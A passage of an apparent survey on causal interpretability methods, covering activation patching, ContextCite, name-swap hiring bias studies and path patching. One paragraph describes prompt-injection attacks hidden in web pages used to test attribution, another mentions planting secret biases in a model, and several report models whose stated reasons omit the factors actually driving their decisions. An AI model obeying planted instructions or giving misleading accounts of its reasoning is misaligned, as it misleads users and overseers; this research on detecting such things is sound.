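Wang and Lu used such images to study how far into a network an object's influence can still be undone. Much of their work uses Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water, so classifiers learn to use the background as a cue.

For each picture, Wang and Lu kept the bird and swapped the background, say from water to land. They ran the classifier on both versions and saved the activations. Then they went back to the original run, overwrote the activations at the background's positions in one layer with those from the other run (a form of activation patching), and let the remaining layers finish. Let mₗ be the resulting score when they did this at layer l. They measured

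Wₗ = (m(x) − mₗ) / (m(x) − m(x′)).

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 4.0 on water and 1.0 on land (invented figures). If overwriting an early layer lowers the score to 1.3, then W = 2.7/3.0 = 0.9, so nearly all of the water's effect is gone. If overwriting a later layer lowers it only to 3.7, then W = 0.1, so the water still has most of its effect even though the activations at its positions now come from a picture of land.

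Wang and Lu say that a cue has locked in when W is 0.2 or less for three measured layers in a row. This happened for most cues, usually a little past the middle of the network:

| Images | Network | Cues that locked in | Median depth (0 = first layer, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
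| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The cue usually spreads before it locks in. Wang and Lu also measured the share of the difference between the two runs that lay at the cue's own positions. In 80 to 89 per cent of the cases where this share halved and the cue locked in, the halving came first. For several layers, then, traces of the water have spread through the network, but overwriting the water's own region still undoes its effect.

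Deleting the water from the picture itself removes its whole effect, by the definition of W. A correction at the water's original positions fails once the information has spread to other positions. The paper's subtitle, which states that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed, makes this result sound stranger than it is. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, some of this failure is inevitable. The standard version computes its answer from a special token that belongs to no part of the image, and Wang and Lu never overwrote that token, so changes to the image tokens after the last of the 12 blocks can't affect the answer. More interestingly, control over the answer is typically gone by the seventh or eighth block. ResNet-50 has no such token and averages over all positions at the end, so its loss of control is more surprising, particularly as the background fills much of the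 picture.

The exact depth of lock-in depends on the experimenter's choices. Overwriting a wider region moved lock-in to later layers but didn't prevent it. Swapping in a different background changed the depth by a median of 0.11, which is more than one block of the transformer. Still, pictures that locked in early with one replacement tended to do so with another (a rank correlation of 0.79 across 2,312 pictures). A sham edit that replaced water with other water did not produce the same pattern. The percentages leave out weak cues, because Wang and Lu kept only those whose removal lowered the score by at least 0.5.

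They then trained a small module to overwrite the cue's region at a layer before lock-in, choosing the layer separately for each picture. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8 to 93.8 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent when they removed the cue from the input. The module also did better than one that always used the best single layer (91.4 per cent), which is good evidence that the choice of layer matters. The results are weaker evidence against editing the input, because training on the correct labels gave the module an advantage.

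### Changing a property by degrees

A lamp is either in a picture or not, but fur can be any shade from white to black. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is an established measure for properties that, like the lamp, are either present or absent. It is the average total effect from the restaurant reviews, applied to pictures. The average may not hold for a particular image, and comparing only two endpoints, such as white and black fur, misses whatever happens between them.

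Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a young man whose brown hair turns grey and then white. A classifier might raise its estimate of his age as his hair turns grey, then lower it as his hair turns white, because platinum blond is fashionable among young people. Comparing only the estimates for brown and white hair would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

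They instead produce a series of pictures, using an image generator that follows written instructions. Such a generator starts from noise and repeatedly predicts what noise to remove. Let e₀ be its prediction without the instruction and e₁ its prediction with it. The generator uses

e = e₀ + k(e₁ − e₀),

so increasing k makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Penzel and Denzler raised k from 1 to 15 with an instruction to darken an animal's fur, ran the classifier on every picture, and averaged the size of the change in its output per step. A score of 0.01 means that the output moved by about one percentage point per step. To check that the changes weren't just noise, they shuffled the order of the pictures 10,000 times and calculated the score again each time.

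One test used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The second network was right 94 per cent of the time on pictures like those in its training data, but only 46 per cent of the time when the colours were reversed. As a dog's fur was darkened in an example picture, both biased networks changed their label at some point, while the unbiased one always output "dog".

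The score is less informative than the curve of outputs because it separates the networks less well. Fur colour scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, whose output also changed, but never enough to change the label. The score also ignores direction, so it doesn't distinguish the two opposite biases. It did separate fur colour from background brightness, which scored at most 0.0006. Even a background score of 0.00006 was statistically significant, so statistical significance doesn't show that a factor is important here.

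### Neurons that respond to absence

A photograph of a Border Collie has no Leonberger to remove, but the Leonberger's absence may still affect the network. Suppose one neuron responds to Border Collies with activation p, another responds to Leonbergers with activation q, and a neuron in the next layer computes p − q. This last neuron is most active when there is a Border Collie and no sign of a Leonberger. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept would lower the neuron's activation.

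Researchers can find such neurons by adding things to an image. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each neuron in the last main layer of a classifier and pasted a small square from another picture into a random corner. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, a random square lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68. A square chosen because it gave the neuron a very low activation lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Some drop was likely because of how the experimenters chose the squares, but these drops are large. The result for ViT-B/16 was less clear, at −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24.

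In ResNet-50, neurons that responded to one class were often suppressed by closely related classes, as with the two breeds of dog. That makes sense, because ruling out a Leonberger helps to identify a Border Collie but does little to distinguish a dog from a car. Hesse and colleagues checked this pattern by looking at examples, so we don't know how common it is.

A classifier can also use the absence of an object as a shortcut. In a real collection of photographs of skin lesions, benign lesions often appear next to coloured patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. The resulting classifier was only 51 per cent accurate on images without patches. A standard remedy penalises the network during training if the patch affects its score for "benign", which raised accuracy to 77 per cent. But when the patches were next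 to malignant lesions instead, this classifier recognised only 17 per cent of the malignant lesions, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer.

Penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" score as well raised accuracy without patches to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased images. Some bias seems to remain, because the improved classifier recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 per cent of those with one. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this method removes the bias.

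### Factors that nobody varied

Removing a lamp from a photograph can show how much a network's output depends on that lamp in that scene. Comparing the two versions doesn't show the effect of anything they share, such as the camera. Shetty and colleagues could remove 80 categories of object from COCO images because somebody had labelled those 80. In medicine, a network may depend on the patient's sex or the hospital's scanner, and there is often no way to edit an image to change either one.

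In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of a network's activity the known factors account for. Without editing anything, their method divides the variance of each layer's activations among many concepts and the outcome that the network predicts, using a few hundred images labelled for both. The variance that the labels can't explain forms a separate share.

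Overlap between concepts makes this difficult. In an invented example, sex alone explains 30 per cent of the variance, income alone explains 20 per cent, and the two together explain 32 per cent. ICON first finds the combinations of concepts and neurons that vary together most strongly. Within each combination, it gives the concept with the largest weight credit for everything that concept explains, and gives the next concept credit only for what it adds. If sex had the larger weight, it would get 30 per cent and income would get 2, leaving 68 unexplained. A linear probe, which tests separately how well each concept can be predicted from the activations, would rate both as important.

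To find out whether the shares are right, Rane and colleagues needed networks for which they knew the answer. They used a simulator that draws simple pictures from 16 attributes, such as the colours and positions of shapes. With the network's weights fixed, they calculated the true importance of a factor z for the activations a at one layer as

Var(E[a | do(z)]) / Var(a).

The researchers set the factor to each of its values, averaged the activations over everything else, and calculated how much of the total variance lay between these averages. Rendering scenes with known contents therefore provides a standard for judging methods that don't edit images.

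The error measures the difference between the estimated and true shares, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Across 90 networks, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at the last two hidden layers, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a simpler statistical method was slightly better (0.14 against 0.15). An error of 0.34 still means that about a third of the importance went to the wrong concepts. The test also suits ICON's way of dividing credit, because the factors that influenced the pictures were independent of one another and the concepts that merely correlated with them had no influence. If a network used both sex and income, ICON could give income too little credit, and the simulation would not reveal it.

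In a harder test on skin images, Rane and colleagues added the circular edge of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the dataset. As that proportion increased, the share that ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. They also tested the network trained without the lens on images in which the lens and melanoma were correlated. In the last two layers, the lens's share was less than 1 per cent according to ICON but up to 12 per cent according to a linear probe. The network's early layers represented the lens because it was in the images, and the later layers filtered it out.

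For brain scans, nobody knew in advance which concepts the networks used. One network could tell binge drinkers from other people with 60 per cent accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. This led Rane and colleagues to retrain the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53 per cent, close to chance. For another network, which estimates age from a brain scan, age explained about 77 per cent of the variance in the output and the 30 other concepts explained almost none. The remaining 22 per cent could come from an unlabelled concept or from non-linear effects of known concepts, and ICON can't distinguish between the two.

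## What changes to a prompt reveal about a language model

An experimenter can delete the lamp sentence and read the new probability of "yes" without looking inside the network, so anyone who can send prompts to a language model can run this kind of experiment, even on commercial models whose weights are secret. If the company also hides the probabilities, the experimenter can estimate them by sending each prompt many times and counting the answers. Choosing what to change is harder, because a real prompt may contain a whole article or a long CV.

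### Deleting sentences at random

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, takes a text, a question and the answer a model has already given, and estimates how much each sentence of the text contributed to that answer. For a text of d sentences, let vᵢ be 1 if a version of the text keeps sentence i and 0 if it leaves it out. The method has four steps:

1. Delete each sentence with probability 1/2.
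2. Run the model on the shortened text and the question, and record the probability p of the original answer. (The model doesn't write a new one.)
3. Repeat this with new random deletions, typically 32 times in all.
4. Find weights that make b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d as close as possible to the log-odds of the original answer.

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article. With only 32 runs, many sets of weights would fit the results equally well. ContextCite therefore uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero by penalising their total size. This is reasonable if few sentences matter, and in this example only two did. Deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

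To test the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted new random sets of sentences and checked whether the weights predicted which deletions would lower the answer's probability most. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time and reading the model's attention weights. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated the test on three models, including two newer ones. The rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They note that the test favours ContextCite, because ContextCite fits its weights to the same quantity that the test measures.

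Finding a planted instruction is a more independent test. Attackers can hide text in a web page that makes a model ignore its user's question. ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B. It appeared to fail in one case on another model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had inserted a string of characters into an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model refuse to summarise it, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed their string, so the refusal did not depend on it.

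All this takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. *Tokengeist* (2026), which applies ContextCite to the conversations of AI agents, uses 64 runs for each attribution, whereas the attention-based methods it tests need one.

### When two sentences carry the same fact

ContextCite assumes that the effects of sentences add up. They don't in the earlier example of the lamp and the candle, where the log-odds fall from 3.0 to 1.0 only if both are deleted. Random deletion does better here than deleting one sentence at a time, because it sometimes deletes both. Without the lasso penalty, the best-fitting weight for each light is 1.0. But these weights predict that deleting only the lamp will lower the log-odds by 1.0, when it won't change them.

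The problem grows with repetition. If m sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds fall by 2.0 only when all of them are deleted, each sentence gets a weight of 2.0 × (1/2)ᵐ⁻¹. That is 0.5 for three sentences and 0.004 for ten. A single run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of deleting all ten, so 32 runs will most likely never do so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble with repeated facts and advise users to set aside a few runs and check the weights against them. That check would probably miss this problem, because those runs would also rarely delete all ten sentences.

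*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey et al., 2026) proposes scoring each part of a prompt by the information it adds to the rest of the prompt. In one of its examples, someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats the advice, and C says to take the second right. The person turns left, and Sengupta and colleagues want the explanation to credit mainly A. But A's and B's advice add nothing to each other, so both score zero, a result the paper proves for exact duplicates. It is useful to know which sentences are duplicates, but no score for single sentences can show that either A's or B's advice would have been enough.

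Sometimes a fact in the prompt is also stored in the model's weights, where deleting text can't remove it. Trinh and colleagues gave models extra training on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions accompanied by six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. After the training, the scores from ContextCite and two similar methods tended to fall, and the passages' ranking changed considerably. They also tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents, but no method was right more than 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

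Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because a passage can support an answer and still score close to zero. But if the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly measures the passage's effect, though it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

Deletion can also change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Another difficulty arises when a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence of the answer, which stays in place during the test, so deleting the source sentence that gave the year of birth may appear to have no effect on the age.

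### Changing the name on a CV

A CV rarely states an applicant's race, so researchers usually can't test the effect of race by deleting a sentence, but they can change the name, which may suggest it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, put different names and pronouns on the same IT workers' CVs, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)", and asked models whether to interview each applicant. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models with public weights. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination, and the results below are averages over four versions of that warning.

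With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and White names differed by no more than about two percentage points in the four public models. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of applicants. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants, and they remained when the researchers cut the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

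Part of the increase may come from measuring the gap in percentage points. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of applicants with the simple prompt and 40 per cent with the realistic one, and a name can't change many decisions when nearly everyone gets an interview. If names shifted the log-odds equally in both settings, a gap of 2 points at the higher rate would become about 4 at the lower, which would still leave most of the 11 points unexplained.

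Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the public models. Using a separate set of artificial scenarios, they averaged each layer's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction u. (They did the same for gender.) Let c be the point halfway between the two averages along u. During the hiring task, they replaced every activation a with

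a′ = a − (a·u − c)u,

where a·u is the position of a along u. All activations then have the same position, c, along this direction, whatever the applicant's name. The remaining gap was usually under 1 point and never more than 2.5. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black university.

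| Model | Applicants accepted with realistic prompts, before and after | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's overall rate. Even if race and gender each made a difference of 12 points, the largest they report in the averaged results, raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would add only about 12 points. The correction probably changed something besides race and gender.

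Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 pairs of applicants through each of 14 models, using prompts with no company description or warning against discrimination. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. The later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no clear racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

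Names changed the outcome more often than the averages show. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.0-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so random sampling shouldn't explain the differences. Something about the particular names, other than the race they suggest, must often matter. A sham edit that swapped one typically White name for another would show how much. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another study of CVs, uses 320 first names and treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for the signals names carry, not as facts about applicants.

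### Letting a language model propose the factors

Researchers tested race and gender because they already suspected that these factors influenced decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of factors. They studied how seven models chose applicants to interview, approved loans and admitted students. For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications, without the decisions on them, and proposed factors that might influence a decision. It also wrote instructions for adding each factor to an application and removing it. Another language model rejected 42 per cent of the proposed factors because the edits also changed something else.

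The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose that adding a factor turns a rejection into an acceptance in 40 pairs and does the opposite in 20. If the factor made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b and c, by calculating

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which here is 19²/60, or about 6.0. A result at least this large would occur by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time, which passes the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

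That threshold is too lenient for testing many factors. If 50 factors had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of factors, which here lowers it to 0.1 per cent and keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent. The 40 and 20 pairs above would then be too few.

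Testing every factor on every application is expensive, so Arcuschin and colleagues worked in stages and dropped factors that were unlikely to reach the threshold. Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, so they set a far stricter threshold for stopping early with a positive result. With 50 factors, that threshold would be about three in a million halfway through the data. Working in stages cut the cost by about a third.

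The search was for hidden influences, so it discarded any factor that the model mentioned as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the answers it checked. These are some of the factors that remained:

| Factor added | Task | Model | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish language ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |
| Black applicant | Hiring | QwQ-32B | +5.1 |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
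| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 |
| Female applicant | Admissions | QwQ-32B | +6.0 |

The job description did not mention Spanish, and nobody had told the system to look for it. Every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities, in line with Karvonen and Marks. The researchers also planted biases in a model by instructing it to secretly favour or penalise a factor, and the search found 85 per cent of them.

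Arcuschin and colleagues use strict thresholds, which tend to bias the reported effect sizes upwards, because a factor with a modest true effect passes only if luck makes its effect look larger in the sample. They describe the effect sizes as lower bounds because the thresholds are so strict, but that description may well fit the number of factors instead. The search also can't find a factor that no language model proposes, and the proposals came from only 30 applications per task.

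### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Editing a prompt offers a way to check the reasons a model gives for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name and pronouns. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams and cited a military background as a sign of discipline. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, and gave as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

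A single pair of answers might differ because the software samples tokens at random. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, collected 50 responses to each version of a question and compared two numbers for each concept in it. One is the concept's measured effect. GPT-4o edited the question to change or remove the concept, and the researchers calculated how far the distribution of answers moved, using

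Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y)),

where P(y) and P′(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the edit. The result is zero if nothing changes. If there are two possible answers and the edit moves one of them from 90 per cent to 50, it is 0.51. The other number is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. Matton and colleagues call a model's explanations faithful to the extent that the two numbers are correlated across concepts.

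One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who both signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is generally incompetent, or that the answer is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
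| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How rich they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the edit removed the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations hide the influence of safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. This role for safety training is plausible but inferred, since the edits show only that mentioning wealth made the models decline to choose.

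GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question was −0.34 and GPT-3.5's was 0.72, but a higher score doesn't mean better behaviour. When the edit swapped the men's wealth, so that the man who asked for help was now the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick him, and its explanations never mentioned this either.

On 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models, with a 90 per cent interval for GPT-4o of 0.24 to 0.86. Scores on 30 medical questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. One medical question was about a cheerleader who had collapsed. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

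An edit can also make an honest explanation look false. If either of an applicant's two qualifications would be enough, removing one won't change the model's decision, so an explanation that mentions both will seem to cite reasons that don't matter. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tests for contradictions instead of measuring effects. It asks models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answer yes to both and give plausible arguments each time, so at least one argument must be wrong.

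### Different routes to the same output

Suppose changing a name from Todd to Tamika raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.5. The network may have inferred the applicant's race and used it in scoring the application, associated that name with certain jobs, or read the rest of the CV differently because of the name. Any of these would produce the same total effect. Arcuschin and colleagues say that tests like theirs can't separate these pathways.

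Testing more edits can narrow the possible explanations. If many different names and a college affiliation all have the same effect, an association with one name is unlikely to explain it. But as Karvonen and Marks point out, an affiliation with Howard University also conveys information about prestige and location. They consider their internal correction better evidence that race is responsible, because they derived the direction from unrelated scenarios and removing it still reduced the effect of the colleges. The change in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate is a reason for some caution, since removing the direction evidently does more than remove race.

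A total effect of zero is just as ambiguous. A name might raise the log-odds by 0.5 through one route and lower them by 0.5 through another, perhaps because a warning against discrimination leads the network to compensate. The output would then be the same as if the network ignored names, until a longer prompt weakened only one route. Nobody has shown that this is why the hiring bias appears with realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks looked for early signs of bias inside models that seemed fair in the simple setting. They found some indication that models later showed more bias when more of the SAE latents affecting the decision were related to race or gender, but they had tested too few models and made too many choices in the process to draw a firm conclusion.

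## How a change is traced through the layers

If changing the name on a CV changes a model's decision, the effect must have passed through the model's activations, where anyone with access to the weights can look for it. The obvious method is to run the model on both versions of the input and subtract one set of activations from the other. For the cellar scene, this gives a long list of differences in every layer, all caused by removing the sentence about the lamp.

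A large difference may still have no effect on the output, because later layers can ignore it. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" depend on two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂:

log-odds = 1.0 + 0 × a₁ + 2 × a₂.

With the lamp, a₁ is 5 and a₂ is 1. Without it, both are 0, and the log-odds fall from 3.0 to 1.0. Although a₁ changes five times as much as a₂, the whole drop comes from a₂. Perhaps a₁ tracks whether the text mentions furniture, which matters only for other questions. Rane and colleagues found a real case of this in the skin-image network whose later layers filtered out the microscope lens.

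In this example, the formula shows which neuron matters. A real network may have dozens of layers between a neuron and the output, so researchers change the neuron's activation and run the rest of the network again.

### Copying an activation from one run to the other

In activation patching, the experimenter gives one component of the network the activation it had on the other input. The component can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer at one token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

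1. Run the network on the original input and save the activations.
2. Run it on the edited input and record the output.
3. Run it on the edited input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.

Suppose the log-odds are 3.0 with the lamp and 1.0 without it, and that restoring one activation in step 3 raises them to 2.6 (invented figures). That activation recovers

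(2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.8

of the effect. Repeating step 3 for every component gives a map of where in the network the lamp makes a difference.

The experimenter can also do the reverse, inserting an activation from the edited run into the original run, as Wang and Lu did with the backgrounds of bird pictures, and measure how much of the effect disappears. If the total effect is 2.0 and the log-odds drop from 3.0 to 2.3, the share lost is 0.7/2.0 = 0.35. Researchers call restoring the original activation "denoising" and inserting the edited one "noising", even when neither input contains any noise.

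The two directions can give very different results for the same component. Restoring tests whether the activation is enough to bring the answer back when everything else comes from the scene without the lamp. Inserting tests whether the network needs the original activation when everything else is intact. With two components that together carry the whole effect, the possibilities include:

| How the two components combine | Share recovered by restoring one | Share lost by replacing one |
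|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1.0 |
| They contribute equally, and the contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The choice of output measure also affects which components a trace finds. Zhang and Nanda recommend the log-odds between two possible answers over the probability of one, because some components make the correct answer less likely and a probability can't fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the edited prompt had already lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than a further 0.03. They therefore found one head only when they used log-odds.

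A pair of inputs reveals only components that respond to the difference between them, whatever the measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, one naming Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden. Patching will find components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that detects that the prompt is about a political leader. In the cellar example, a component that recognises a question about reading has the same activation in both runs, so copying that activation changes nothing, even though the network may be unable to answer without it.

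### Direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects. The aspirin is a mediator, an intermediate cause that carries part of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a language model's output. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularizing causal methods in the field.

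Let m(x, z(x′)) be the output measure when the network runs on the original input x but the mediator z has the activation it would have on the edited input x′. Then

- total effect = m(x′) − m(x),
- direct effect = m(x′, z(x)) − m(x),
- indirect effect = m(x, z(x′)) − m(x).

The direct effect is the effect of the edit when the mediator keeps its original activation, and the indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator. With the invented figures, the total effect is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, the direct effect is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4 and the indirect effect is 2.3 − 3.0 = −0.7. In a linear network, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total. Here they add up to −1.1, and the remaining −0.9 is an interaction, a loss that occurs only when removing the lamp affects both the mediator and the rest of the network. One study could therefore correctly report that the mediator accounts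 for 80 per cent of the effect, by counting everything except the direct effect, and another that it accounts for 35 per cent, by counting only the indirect effect.

The shares from separate patches also need not add up to one. If an early component passes information about the lamp to a later one, restoring either might recover 0.8 of the effect. The shares then total 1.6 because the same effect is counted twice. If the effect depends on several components together, restoring only one may recover almost nothing.

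In a study of gender bias in GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of changing single neurons added up to much less than the effect of changing the input. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional increase in the ratio, here about 93. The edit also removes the profession, so not all of this effect is due to gender. Over many professions and sentences, the total effect averaged 112.3 in the smallest standard version of GPT-2. The effects of separately changing each neuron at the edited word added up to only 4.0.

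Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects, but the use of ratios could produce much of the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. If ten neurons each independently multiplied the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects would be 0.6 each, which add up to 6, while their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. On the log-odds scale, there would be no interaction. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure, so ratios may not explain the whole gap.

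They also studied attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11 per cent of their joint effect. But the total effect for the small GPT-2 was only 0.25 on this task, and when effects are this small, multiplying the ratios gives nearly the same result as adding the effects. The more useful finding is that changing just 10 of the model's 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

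### Following a single route

Restoring a head's activation changes everything that depends on it, so the result combines the effects of all the routes from that head to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these routes. Path patching replaces a head's activation only in the input to one chosen component and keeps all other heads between the two at their original activations.

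They used it to explain how the small GPT-2 finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the correct name, here "Mary", to the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. For the comparison, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence. They then looked for heads that influence those three, and found four that steer them away from the repeated name. Heads further back detect the repetition. Their explanation includes 26 heads in total. When they replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds.

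The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing anything about the heads.

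Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. In many networks, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. With two such layers, f₀ and f₁, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times because there are four routes: through both layers, through either one alone, and around both. To test the route through both layers, the experimenter uses the edited input for the first x in the formula and the original for the other three. The number of routes doubles with each added layer, so nobody can test them all in a large model.

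A hypothesis names the routes that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test it by feeding other inputs into all the remaining routes, which should leave the output unchanged. They calculate

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output when only the supposedly irrelevant routes change) / (average change when all the routes under study change).

The result can be negative because two routes may cancel each other out, in which case changing only one can do more harm than changing both.

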